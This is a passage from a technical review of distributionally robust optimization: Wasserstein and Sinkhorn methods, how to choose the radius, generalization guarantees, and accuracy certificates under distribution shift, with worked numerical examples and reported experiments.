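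The third experiment applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The task was to keep a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, for at most 400 steps. During training, the adversary replaced each new state s′ with a state s that minimised the immediate reward r(s) plus γ times the cost of moving from s′ to s. Sinha and colleagues then changed the pole's mass and length by a factor of two and gravity by a factor of five, and recorded the average number of steps over 1,000 trials:

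| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents lasted 400 steps with a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the perturbations made it explore more. Of the three experiments, only this one tests a physical change instead of an artificial perturbation of the inputs, and it shows the largest gains. However, the comparison included no other robust method, and no certificate covered these changes.

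### Limits of the method

The guarantees only cover small shifts. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ on MNIST, the inner problem lost strong concavity on more than 10% of the data, and the differences between the robust methods became less clear. They also compared the method with rivals trained against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. At the larger training budget, the penalty method did better on unmodified images and under imperceptible attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially of the kind the rivals were trained against.

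The computational guarantee does not extend to a cost based on the largest pixel change. This cost depends only on the pixel that changes most, so it does not curve upwards in every direction, and subtracting it cannot make the inner objective strongly concave. For this cost, Sinha and colleagues give a separate heuristic that alternates gradient steps with a correction based on sorting the pixel changes.

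The certificate bounds the average loss, and for the cross-entropy loss this also gives a bound on the error rate. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When the model misclassifies an example, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The worst-case error rate is therefore at most the certified loss divided by 0.69. For example, a certified loss of 0.1 guarantees an error rate of at most about 14%. If the certified loss is above 0.69, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee about accuracy.

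The sampling term is the most serious obstacle. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical uses. If a network has as many parameters as training examples, √(d/n) is 1 before multiplying by the constants, which exceeds the 0.69 at which the bound stops being informative about accuracy. The plots that compare the certificate with the test loss omit this term, so the plotted curves are exact or nearly exact worst cases around a sample, not high-probability guarantees for the population. In *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, Le and Malick (2024) later proved exact guarantees that avoid the curse of dimensionality for a wide range of robust models, including deep networks with nonsmooth activations.

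A weaker form of the certificate has no sampling term. Applying duality to a test set instead of P shows that the loss under any shift of that test set within radius ρ is at most γρ plus the average surrogate loss on the test points. The same bound holds for the average loss when an attacker can move each test point by a squared distance of up to ρ. This version does not cover other samples from the population, but it needs no assumption about the number of parameters.

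### Sinkhorn DRO: averaging instead of maximising

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, removed the need to find the inner maximum by changing the distance between distributions. The Sinkhorn distance is the least value, over transport plans, of

average transport cost + η · KL(plan, Pₙ × ν)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ν is a reference measure such as ordinary volume, and η sets the strength of the second term. This term favours plans that spread the mass from each training point. The surrogate loss becomes

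γη · log E[exp(ℓ(w; z)/(γη))]

where z is a random point near zᵢ, with density proportional to exp(−c(z, zᵢ)/η) when ν is volume. With squared distance, z is the training point plus Gaussian noise of variance η/2 in each coordinate. The three researchers later used the same kind of softened maximum for adversarial training, with uniform noise in a ball. As η tends to zero, the surrogate approaches the one that Sinha and colleagues use.

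For the linear loss 2z with γ = 4, the Sinkhorn surrogate is 2z + 0.25 for every η, the same as without smoothing. The worst-case distribution still has mean z + 0.25, but it is now a Gaussian instead of a single point. More generally, Wang and colleagues show that the worst case of a linear loss is the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty, so smoothing preserves this exact link to regularisation.

In the ReLU example, with loss max(z, 0), γ = 4 and a training point at −0.05, gradient ascent returned 0 instead of the correct value, 0.0125. The Sinkhorn surrogate is about 0.026 for η = 0.01 and 0.0127 for η = 0.001, and estimating it requires no ascent. About 24% of the noisy points fall above zero, where the loss is positive, when η = 0.01, but only 1.3% do when η = 0.001. A smaller η therefore approximates the Wasserstein problem better but requires more samples to find these points.

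The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true mean, so a plain estimate of the surrogate and its gradient is biased. Wang and colleagues reduce this bias by combining estimates that use 1, 2, 4, 8 or more samples, with the larger numbers chosen less often. If the loss is bounded, and is convex and Lipschitz in the weights, reaching an objective value within δ of the optimum takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches ERM and does not depend on the size of the training set. They find the γ that matches a chosen radius by repeatedly narrowing an interval that contains it.

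The Sinkhorn worst case does not automatically bound the Wasserstein worst case. If ν is volume, the ball contains only continuous distributions, so it excludes the empirical distribution of the training data. The smallest non-empty ball contains only that distribution blurred by Gaussian noise, and the method reduces to ERM on noisy inputs. Wang and colleagues consider continuous worst cases more realistic, since the worst case in a Wasserstein ball around n training points can be supported on at most n + 1 points.

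A newsvendor experiment supports this view. DRO with a type-1 Wasserstein ball gives the same order quantity as ERM because the loss has the same Lipschitz constant in demand for every order quantity, so the penalty is constant. Sinkhorn DRO produced better order quantities than ERM and the other DRO methods for all three demand distributions and at sample sizes of 10, 30 and 100.

Wang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on features that a pretrained network had extracted from four image collections, and tested the classifiers under two gradient attacks and two kinds of random noise. As the perturbations grew, the error rate rose more slowly for Sinkhorn DRO than for ERM, Kullback–Leibler DRO or Wasserstein DRO. The Wasserstein baseline used gradient ascent in the style of Sinha and colleagues, which was slow and gave unsatisfactory classifiers, partly because the inner problem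 was not always concave. Sinkhorn DRO therefore outperformed this heuristic, but the experiment did not test an exact Wasserstein solution or Sinkhorn training of a whole network.

### Sampling the worst case

Several later papers extend Sinkhorn training to non-convex losses. Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also allow unbounded losses. They use a nested gradient method with one dual variable for each data point, and prove that the number of steps and samples it needs does not depend on dataset size or the number of parameters.

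Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, draws points from the worst-case distribution itself. With cost ½‖z − zᵢ‖², each inner step is

z ← z + τ[∇ℓ(w; z)/γ − (z − zᵢ)] + √(2τη) · Gaussian noise

where τ is the step size and the gradient is with respect to the input. Without the noise, this is gradient ascent on the inner objective of Sinha and colleagues. With the noise, called Langevin dynamics, the point can leave a flat region or a minor peak. In the ReLU example, noise would eventually carry the point from −0.05 to the positive side.

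The convergence proof replaces strong concavity with a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that the noisy steps converge to the target distribution at a steady rate. Distributions with several peaks can satisfy this inequality, so γ can be smaller. The proof still requires smooth gradients, so the theorem does not cover ReLU networks. Convergence can also become very slow when η is small and high barriers separate the peaks.

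The basic version needs on the order of 1/δ⁶ gradient evaluations to reduce the gradient norm to δ. A second version updates the sampled points and the weights together and needs on the order of 1/δ⁴ steps, but its analysis assumes infinitely many sampled points. Wang found that it also converged with finitely many points in a classification experiment. The sampled points also serve as stress tests, since they show which inputs the model handles badly.

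*Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) uses the reference measure to shape where the worst-case distribution can put its mass. An engineer could use this to exclude physically impossible disturbances. When data are scarce, a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability may make controllers overly cautious, and this approach is meant to reduce that caution.

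### Training for a chosen radius

Bai and colleagues return to a fixed radius and replace duality with the first-order expansion of the type-2 worst case. Their method fine-tunes networks that already resist pointwise attacks. It minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the difference between the predictions on original and perturbed images. The perturbations come from the type-2 attack that Bai, Jiang and colleagues had used on such networks.

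In that attack, the distance each image moves depends on the gradients of the whole training set, which change after every weight update. The method therefore estimates the root-mean-square gradient from a random 10% of the images and gives each batch a larger or smaller budget according to its own gradients. Bai and colleagues applied it to five CIFAR-10 networks for at most 20 passes through the original training images. The table gives the percentage of correct test predictions before and after fine-tuning, with a radius of 8/255 in the largest pixel change and the best of several configurations for each network:

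| Original training data | Unmodified images | Pointwise attack | Type-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, first network | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only, second network | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Additional real images | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, first network | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
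| 20 million synthetic images, second network | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Every network improved under the type-2 attack and lost accuracy on unmodified images. The three networks trained with extra data also became weaker against pointwise attacks, possibly because the fine-tuning used only the original images. The type-2 evaluation used the same kind of 20-step attack as the training, so a different attack might find more errors. The method controls the radius directly and works at a standard benchmark size, but it provides no certificate.

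### Certificates without smoothness

Chu's concave bound does not require a smooth loss or a large γ. For a type-2 ball, its least concave majorant is a function of the squared distance moved. In the ReLU example with a training point at −0.05, this gives a worst-case increase in loss of 5ρ for ρ up to 0.01 and √ρ − 0.05 for larger ρ. At ρ = 0.0025 the increase is 0.0125, which the adversary attains by moving a quarter of the mass a distance of 0.1.

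Chu also derives a lower bound on the increase by considering a separate adversary for each training point, which moves only a fraction of that point's mass. With many training points, the two bounds can differ because the upper bound treats every point as if its loss could rise as fast as that of the most sensitive one. The surrogate loss of Sinha and colleagues avoids this because it is computed by solving a separate problem for each point, so it can be tighter when the network is smooth enough to compute it.

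## Choosing the radius and what it guarantees about unseen data

The radius can cover sampling error, which is the difference between the training data and the distribution P that produced them. It can also cover a real shift, where the test data follow a different distribution. Sampling error shrinks as the training set grows, so the radius that covers it can shrink too. Collecting more data from P does not reduce a shift, so the radius that covers it has to stay fixed.

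### Containing the true distribution

The direct way to cover sampling error is to make the ball around the training data large enough to contain P with high probability. When it does, the adversary could choose P, so the worst-case loss is at least the true expected loss. This holds for all models at once, so the guarantee does not depend on how complex the models are, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out.

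The required radius comes from a theorem that Fournier and Guillin proved in 2015. Suppose the data have d dimensions, with d above 2, and light tails, as bounded and Gaussian data do. For r up to 1, the type-1 distance between P and the n training points is r or more with probability at most

c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n · rᵈ)

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a radius proportional to n^(−1/d). Leaving out the constants:

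| Training points | d = 10 | d = 100 | n^(−1/2), for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.032 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.00003 |

Halving the radius takes 2ᵈ times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much for d = 10 and about 10³⁰ times as much for d = 100.

The rate is slow because a sample fills a high-dimensional space sparsely. Suppose P is uniform on a cube with sides of length 1. Turning a million training points into P requires moving mass from those points to every part of the cube. Comparing volumes shows that at least half of the mass must travel 0.21 or more in 10 dimensions, and 2.15 or more in 100 dimensions, where two random points are only about 4.1 apart. In 100 dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between the sample and P is therefore more than 1. No proof can give a faster rate for general distributions, although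 special ones, such as those with finitely many outcomes, allow it.

### Bounding the loss with a smaller ball

A ball that contains P gives a valid bound for every possible loss function, but training needs the bound only for the models under consideration. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), containing P is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, and as the sample size grows, the smallest radius that works often shrinks much faster than the radius needed to contain P.

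For example, the worst-case hinge loss of a single fixed classifier over a type-1 ball is its average loss plus r‖w‖∗. If its losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 10,000 points falls short of the true loss by at most about 0.008 with 95% probability. With ‖w‖∗ = 1, a radius of 0.008 is enough to cover this gap in any number of dimensions, while n^(−1/10) is 0.40.

This argument works only for a classifier chosen before seeing the data. Training picks the one that performs best on the sample, so the bound has to hold for all candidates simultaneously. Several results achieve this with a radius of order n^(−1/2), but they rely on assumptions about the models, the losses and the tails of the data instead of coverage.

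### The profile method

Blanchet and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing the radius in the paper that derived the square-root lasso from a type-2 ball. Let w* be the weights with the lowest expected loss under P. The ball only has to contain some distribution for which w* is optimal, so it need not contain P. The profile function is the transport cost from the training data to the nearest such distribution, and its 95% quantile sets the size of the ball. The weights that are optimal for at least one distribution in the ball then form a 95% confidence region for w*, which also contains the robust solution.

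With squared loss, for example, the best single-value summary of P is its mean. Giving the sample that mean with the least movement means shifting every point by the error of the sample mean. For the million points in the 100-dimensional cube, this error is about 0.003, while the sample's distance to P is more than 1. The profile method needs a smaller radius because it has to cover only the d numbers in w*, whereas a distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom.

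For the square-root lasso with d features and confidence 1 − α, Blanchet and colleagues derive the penalty strength

r = π/(π − 2) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. At 95% confidence with 10,000 data points, r is 0.077 for 10 features and 0.096 for 100. The formula does not contain the noise level, so one can set r before fitting the model. On simulated and real data, this choice performed about as well as cross-validation without the repeated training.

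The rule assumes that the linear model is correct, with errors independent of the inputs. The general theory is also asymptotic. It keeps the dimension fixed as n grows, so it does not establish how large n must be.

### Guarantees for finite samples

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, removed the need for n to go to infinity. The main assumption limits how easily a sample can misrepresent P. For some constant τ and every distribution Q,

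W(Q, P) ≤ √(τ · KL(Q, P))

For the type-1 distance, this condition is equivalent to P having tails about as light as a Gaussian's. The type-2 version is stricter.

The assumption leads to a bound as follows. Suppose the average training loss is lower than the true loss by ε, and the loss has Lipschitz constant L. The sample then resembles some distribution Q at a distance of at least ε/L from P, and by the assumption its divergence from P is at least ε²/(τL²). The probability that n independent draws from P resemble Q is roughly exp(−n · KL(Q, P)), so it is at most about exp(−nε²/(τL²)). Setting this to e^(−t) gives, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

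true loss ≤ average loss + L·√(τt/n)

The last term is a Lipschitz penalty with radius √(τt/n).

Gao extends the bound to a family of models with d parameters by applying it to a fine grid of parameter values. This raises the radius to the order of √(d·log n / n) and leaves a remainder that shrinks like 1/n, or d/n for type 2. Ignoring constants, the radius for a million data points is about 0.012 when d = 10 and 0.037 when d = 100. A finer measure of complexity sometimes removes the dependence on d.

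The argument bounds the true loss by a penalised loss, so it carries over to the worst-case loss only where the penalised and worst-case losses are close. For type 1, the loss must still have its steepest slope far from the data, as the hinge loss does. For type 2, the gradient of the loss must change smoothly.

### Linear models: coverage in one dimension

*On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) applies the coverage argument to the margins of linear models. A ball of radius r around the training data corresponds to a ball of radius r‖w‖∗ around the training margins, and the guarantee holds if this one-dimensional ball contains the true distribution of the margin. For the type-1 Wasserstein distance, the required radius shrinks like n^(−1/2). The argument also works for risk measures other than the expected loss, such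 as CVaR.

Wu and colleagues assume light tails and bounded weights. They also require ‖w‖∗ to stay above a positive constant, since the ball around the margins would otherwise shrink to nothing. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had used similar limits to prove an n^(−1/2) rate, up to logarithmic factors, for type-1 balls and Lipschitz losses. They note that the lower limit on ‖w‖∗ is restrictive in classification. In regression with movable targets it always holds, because the relevant vector is (w, −1).

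Wu and colleagues state the same rate for every type p, but for types above 1 the coverage step can't hold for all data. Suppose the true margin is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In a sample of 10,000, the share of positive margins is typically off by about 0.005. Correcting this means moving 0.5% of the mass a distance of 2, so the type-2 distance is √(0.005 × 4), or about 0.14. This distance shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Gao's type-2 bounds avoid this problem because they control the error in the loss directly.

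### Deep networks

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, proved bounds without a remainder for general classes of models, and showed that such bounds can also cover shifts at test time. Their proof needed differentiable losses and a squared Euclidean cost. Le and Malick removed both restrictions, so their theorem allows ReLU units and max-pooling. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case loss over all distributions within transport cost ρ of the training data is at least the true loss, for every model in the family, provided that

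ρ > α/√n and n > 16(α + β)²/ρ_crit²

The data must lie in a bounded region. The constants α and β grow with the largest possible loss and with an entropy integral, which measures how rich the family is and is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. If the cost is the squared distance, ρ is the square of the type-2 radius, so that radius shrinks like n^(−1/4).

The critical radius ρ_crit is the smallest budget that lets the adversary move all the mass of P to where some model in the family has its highest loss. Above this radius, that model's worst-case loss equals its maximum loss, so the guarantee is trivial. The theorem requires ρ_crit to be positive, which rules out any family containing a model with constant loss. A classification network whose output weights are all zero has constant cross-entropy loss, so the set of permitted weights must exclude this case.

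The constants are also very large. If the largest loss, the entropy integral, ρ_crit and a constant for the ball's geometry were all 1, the theorem would require about 2.6 million training points at 95% confidence. With an entropy integral of 1,000, as the square-root scaling might suggest for a million parameters, it would require about 6 × 10¹¹. Le and Malick estimate the geometric constant for linear and logistic regression, but not for networks. Their theorem proves that the required budget for a network can shrink faster than n^(−1/d), but it does not provide a usable radius.

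### Keeping the radius fixed

Adversarial training keeps the same radius however large the dataset is. For this setting, Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, compare the lowest worst-case loss around the training data with the lowest worst-case loss around P, using the same radius for both. Duality turns both into averages of the same transformed loss, as in Sinha and colleagues' certificate, so the proof needs only the concentration of averages. For losses between 0 and β, the probability that one value exceeds the other by 2Dₙ + ε or more is at most

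exp(−2nε²/β²)

where Dₙ measures the complexity of the models and vanishes as n grows under suitable conditions. With β = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, this probability is about 0.03% in each direction.

The result covers transport costs that earlier guarantees did not. One such cost lets an input move up to a distance δ for free and charges for any movement beyond that, which softens the hard limit of ordinary adversarial training. Birrell and Shen also treat an adversary that first reweights the training points and then moves them, paying for both. The size of the combined change from P to Q is

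min over R of { D_f(R, P) + C(R, Q) }

where R is the reweighted distribution and C is the transport cost. In the example with training points at 0.5 and 2, raising the weight of the harder point to 0.75 costs 0.131 in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Moving that point by a further 0.2 costs 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. For a total of 0.281, the expected hinge loss rises from 0.25 to 0.525. Earlier experiments had found that adding reweighting improves adversarial training. The guarantee for this combination applies only to classification, and it is weaker when some class is rare.

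### What robustness gains and costs under a shift

For a loss with an exact Lipschitz penalty, the radii needed to cover sampling error and distribution shift add up. If a radius of 0.01 covers sampling error and the test distribution lies within 0.1 of P, a radius of 0.11 covers both. With 100 times as much data, the total falls only to 0.101.

A bound on the worst case always grows with the radius, so it cannot show whether a larger radius helps on a particular target distribution. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the excess loss, which is the model's loss on the target minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve there. Let s be the type-1 distance between the source distribution, which produced the training data, and the target. Let L be a Lipschitz constant that holds for all candidate models.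 For ERM, the bound contains the term L·s. For DRO with radius r, two terms replace it:

L · max(s − r, 0) + Λ(r)

Here Λ(r) is the most that the best source model's loss can increase when the source is replaced by a distribution within r of it. Both bounds also contain a sampling term of order n^(−1/2) and the difference between the lowest possible losses on the source and the target.

Suppose L = 5, the loss of the best source model rises by at most 2 per unit of shift, and the shift is s = 0.1. The ERM term is 0.5. For DRO, the two terms sum to at most 0.35 with radius r = 0.05, 0.2 with r = 0.1 and 0.4 with r = 0.2. The bound is lowest when the radius equals the shift, and increasing the radius further only raises the bound.

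This comparison of upper bounds unfairly favours DRO. With enough data, ERM finds the best source model (if there is only one), and that model's loss also rises by at most Λ(s) on the target, so ERM has the same guarantee of 0.2 in this example. The real advantage of DRO is that its solution may have a much smaller worst-case loss than the best source model, but the theorem's bound does not include this gain.

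### Robust satisficing

It is often easier to name an acceptable loss than a plausible distance between distributions. Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from an acceptable loss τ and finds the model with the smallest k such that

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ + k · W(Q, Pₙ) for every distribution Q

The fragility k limits how fast the loss can rise above τ as the data shift, and the shift is not restricted to a ball. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the smallest possible k is ‖w‖∗ by duality, so robust satisficing picks the weights with the smallest ‖w‖∗ among those whose average training loss is at most τ. This is the constrained form of training with a norm penalty.

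If τ exceeds the lowest possible training loss by ε, Li and colleagues' bound for robust satisficing replaces L·s with k·s + ε. The method allows a higher loss on the source to reduce sensitivity to the shift, since k is never larger than L.

They illustrate the difference with the loss |1 − xz|, where x between 0 and 1 is the decision and z is the data. All the source data lie at z = 1, and all the target data lie at z = a. ERM chooses x = 1, and so does DRO for every radius below 1. Robust satisficing chooses x = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.3, the target losses are:

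| Target a | ERM and DRO | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

Robust satisficing does better if the target lies above about 1.18 or below 0, and worse in between. DRO has the same loss as ERM in this example, but a different bound. Li and colleagues cite a result that, for convex problems, DRO and robust satisficing can produce the same solutions if one matches r to τ. Here the match exists only at a radius of exactly 1, where every x has the same worst-case loss.

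### Using partial knowledge of the shift

If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, one can set r = s, and Li and colleagues' bounds are better for DRO than for robust satisficing. The bounds are better for robust satisficing when the direction is known but the size is so badly underestimated that the target lies outside the DRO ball.

Li and colleagues tested this on a newsvendor who stocks two products and loses more from running out of the second. They shifted the mean demand and let the adversary choose only among Gaussian distributions with different means. They gave DRO and robust satisficing the size of the shift and drew 500 random directions for it. DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO improved on ERM mainly when demand for the second product rose, because DRO ordered more of that product.

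When they fixed the direction and misstated the size, the results again depended on which product's demand rose. If demand rose mainly for the second product and the stated size was far too small, both robust methods could beat ERM, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. If demand rose mainly for the first product, both methods protected the wrong stock, and greatly overstating the size made them much worse than ERM.

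In a larger simulation with ten stores, demand rose after the initial order, and emergency orders cost 30 per unit. Both robust methods generally had lower total costs than ERM when the stated shift was too small. When the stated shift was too large and initial orders cost only 5 per unit, DRO overstocked and did substantially worse than ERM. When initial orders cost 20 per unit, DRO's orders were more cautious, and it could beat robust satisficing. How much a given error in the radius adds to the total therefore depends on the costs in the application.

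### Why cross-validation does not reveal the shift

Gao notes that practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation. The held-out points come from the same distribution as the training points, so cross-validation tunes the radius for sampling error. This can improve ordinary test performance, but it gives no information about a later shift in the distribution.

In the example with loss |1 − xz|, every held-out source point lies at z = 1. The validation loss of robust satisficing is ε, so cross-validation selects ε = 0 even if the target lies at z = 3. For DRO, the validation loss is zero at every radius below 1, so cross-validation gives no basis for choosing among these radii.

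Li and colleagues conclude that training data alone give no principled way to set the radius for a shift. It has to be based on other information, such as the known error of a sensor, the size of past changes or some data from the new environment. Even new data do not give the radius directly, because two samples of a million points from the same 100-dimensional cube would appear to be more than 1 apart, although there is no shift between them. For a linear model, one can instead compare the one-dimensional distributions of its scores. The distance between them divided by ‖w‖∗ gives a lower bound on the shift in the inputs, up to a much smaller sampling error.

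## Certifying a trained model against distribution shift

A certificate produced during training has to hold for every model that training might have chosen, which makes its sampling term large. After training there is only one model to certify, and fresh test data give a reliable estimate of its accuracy however many parameters it has. With 10,000 independent test examples and a measured accuracy of 90%, the 99.9% lower confidence limit is about 89%. Bounding how far the accuracy can fall when the distribution shifts is harder.

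### One input or a whole distribution

Most research on certified robustness concerns single inputs. A per-input certificate guarantees that the prediction for one input stays the same under every perturbation up to some radius. Such certificates cover a distribution shift only if no input moves further than its certified radius. A distributional certificate bounds the model's average loss or accuracy under every shift within some distance of the original distribution, but doesn't guarantee any particular prediction. If that distance is the type-1 Wasserstein distance, some inputs can move far as long as others move little.

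Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, give a distributional certificate based on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to each input before classifying it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, moving an input by a distance t changes its probability of correct classification by at most

ψ(t) = erf(t/(2√2·σ))

where the error function erf rises from 0 at zero towards 1.

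Let σ = 1, and suppose that 1% of the inputs move by 10 and the rest stay put, so the average movement is 0.1. A guarantee that allows every input the same maximum movement would have to allow 10. Since ψ(10) is above 0.999999, that guarantee would not rule out the accuracy falling to zero. The distributional certificate depends only on the average movement, and ψ(0.1) is 0.040, so the accuracy falls by at most 4.0 percentage points. The actual fall is at most 1 point, because only 1% of the inputs moved. The certificate is looser because it also covers every other shift with the same average, including one that moves all inputs by 0.1.

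### Smoothing against Wasserstein shifts

The method of Kumar and colleagues has three steps:

1. Choose a distance between inputs and a noise distribution around each input. Find a concave function ψ such that, for two inputs at distance t, the probabilities of any event under the two noise distributions differ by at most ψ(t).
2. Draw one noisy copy of each labelled test example and classify it. From the share of correct answers, compute a lower confidence limit A on the accuracy.
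3. For a Wasserstein radius ε, certify an accuracy of A − ψ(ε).

The proof uses the transport plan from the original distribution to the shifted one. When the plan moves an input a distance t, the probability of a correct answer changes by at most ψ(t). The overall change is therefore at most the average of ψ(t) over the plan, and because ψ is concave, this is at most ψ of the average distance. Chu's concave bound has a similar form, but Chu has to derive the function from the network's layers, whereas ψ depends only on the noise. The certificate therefore needs no Lipschitz constant and works for any classifier, provided that each input keeps its label as it moves.

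For Gaussian noise, the bound cannot be improved without using more information about the classifier. A linear classifier attains it if every input starts on the correct side, ε/2 from the boundary, and moves straight across by ε. More noise makes ψ smaller but the inputs harder to classify, so Kumar and colleagues also trained their networks on noisy inputs.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of lighting changes, because a new colour balance alters almost every pixel. Kumar and colleagues therefore measure some shifts by the parameters of a transformation, and add the noise to those parameters. For example, the colour shift θ = (1, −1, 0) doubles the red intensities, halves the green ones and rescales the image so that its highest intensity is 1. This shift has length √2 however many pixels it changes. With σ = 10, one of the noise levels they used, an average shift of √2 lowers the accuracy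 by at most 5.6 points. The method requires that applying two transformations in turn has the same effect as applying one with the sum of their parameters.

| Shift | Added noise | Largest fall in accuracy at radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| Colour balance | Gaussian | erf(ε/(2√2·σ)) |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform between 0 and a | ε/a, up to 1 |
| Hue | Random rotation over the full circle | 0 |
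| Colour balance | Keep one random colour channel, rescaled | 0 |

The last two rows contain zeros because the noise completely hides the shift. A hue rotated by 40 degrees is still uniformly distributed after a random rotation over the full circle. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9% accuracy under hue shifts of any size and 87.1% under colour shifts of any size. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

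Another test let the attacker divide an average pixel budget among the images and skip the hardest ones to attack. The smoothed network's certified accuracy was well above an undefended network's measured accuracy under this attack.

The bound also applies in reverse, from shifted data to the original distribution. Some data owners perturb images before releasing them so that models trained on them do badly on clean images. If the average size of the perturbations is at most ε, a smoothed model's accuracy on clean images is at least its accuracy on held-out perturbed images minus ψ(ε). This limits how "unlearnable" such a dataset can be, although smoothing itself substantially reduced accuracy.

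### Bounds from the mean and variance of the loss

A limit on input movement can't describe a change in class proportions, because that would require some labels to change. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H instead. For distributions with densities p and q,

H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) dz

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its square is an f-divergence whose function f grows only linearly, so a Hellinger ball contains distributions with some mass outside the support of the original distribution. At distance ρ, the share of this new data can be as high as s = ρ²(2 − ρ²).

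For a loss between 0 and M, with mean μ and variance V under the original distribution, the expected loss anywhere in the ball is at most

μ + 2(1 − ρ²)·√(sV) + s·(M − μ − V/(M − μ))

as long as ρ² is at most 1 − 1/√(1 + (M − μ)²/V). At that limit the expression reaches M, the largest possible loss, so the method gives no useful bound at larger distances. The second term is a variance penalty like that of the chi-square ball. The third arises because new data can have the maximum loss.

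The proof treats the square root of each density as a vector of length one, so that the integral above is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an error rate e, the bound simplifies to

sin²( arcsin √e + arccos(1 − ρ²) )

The first angle represents the original error rate, and the second is the most that the shift can add. Giving more weight to misclassified examples attains this limit, so the bound is exact for the whole ball. For a classifier with 10% error, it gives:

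| Distance ρ | Share of new data allowed | Change allowed in a 50:50 class mix | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 43:57 | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 36:64 | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 23:77 | 32.4% |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | 12:88 | 46.4% |

To compute the certificate, one runs the model on labelled test data, records the losses, and replaces their mean and standard deviation with upper confidence limits. For 10,000 test examples with 10% error and ρ = 0.1, this raises the certified error from 20.0% to 22.4% at 99% confidence. Weber and colleagues' published finite-sample formula gives a slightly lower figure because it omits the confidence margin from the leading mean term. At ρ = 0, their formula would put the true loss below the sample average with 99% probability, which cannot hold in general. Adding the missing margin makes little difference for large test sets.

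The method needs only the model's losses, so it scales easily. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and to language models on two text datasets. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind at that scale.

The bound is much looser for one kind of shift, such as a change in class mix, than for the whole ball. Suppose the 10% error is an average of 5% on one class and 15% on another. Changing the mix from 50:50 to 36:64 raises the error only to 11.4%, while the certified bound is 20%. Weber and colleagues saw such a gap when they drew 100,000 random class mixes for an image dataset and a text dataset. All the results were within the bounds, but random mixes rarely come near the worst case.

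The bound was much closer to the true error on coloured digits. In the training set, digits 0–4 were green and 5–9 were red, and the classifier relied on the colours, so it failed when they were swapped. If the classifier is right on every original image and wrong on every swapped one, the true error and the bound are both 1 − γ on a mixture in which a fraction γ of the images are original.

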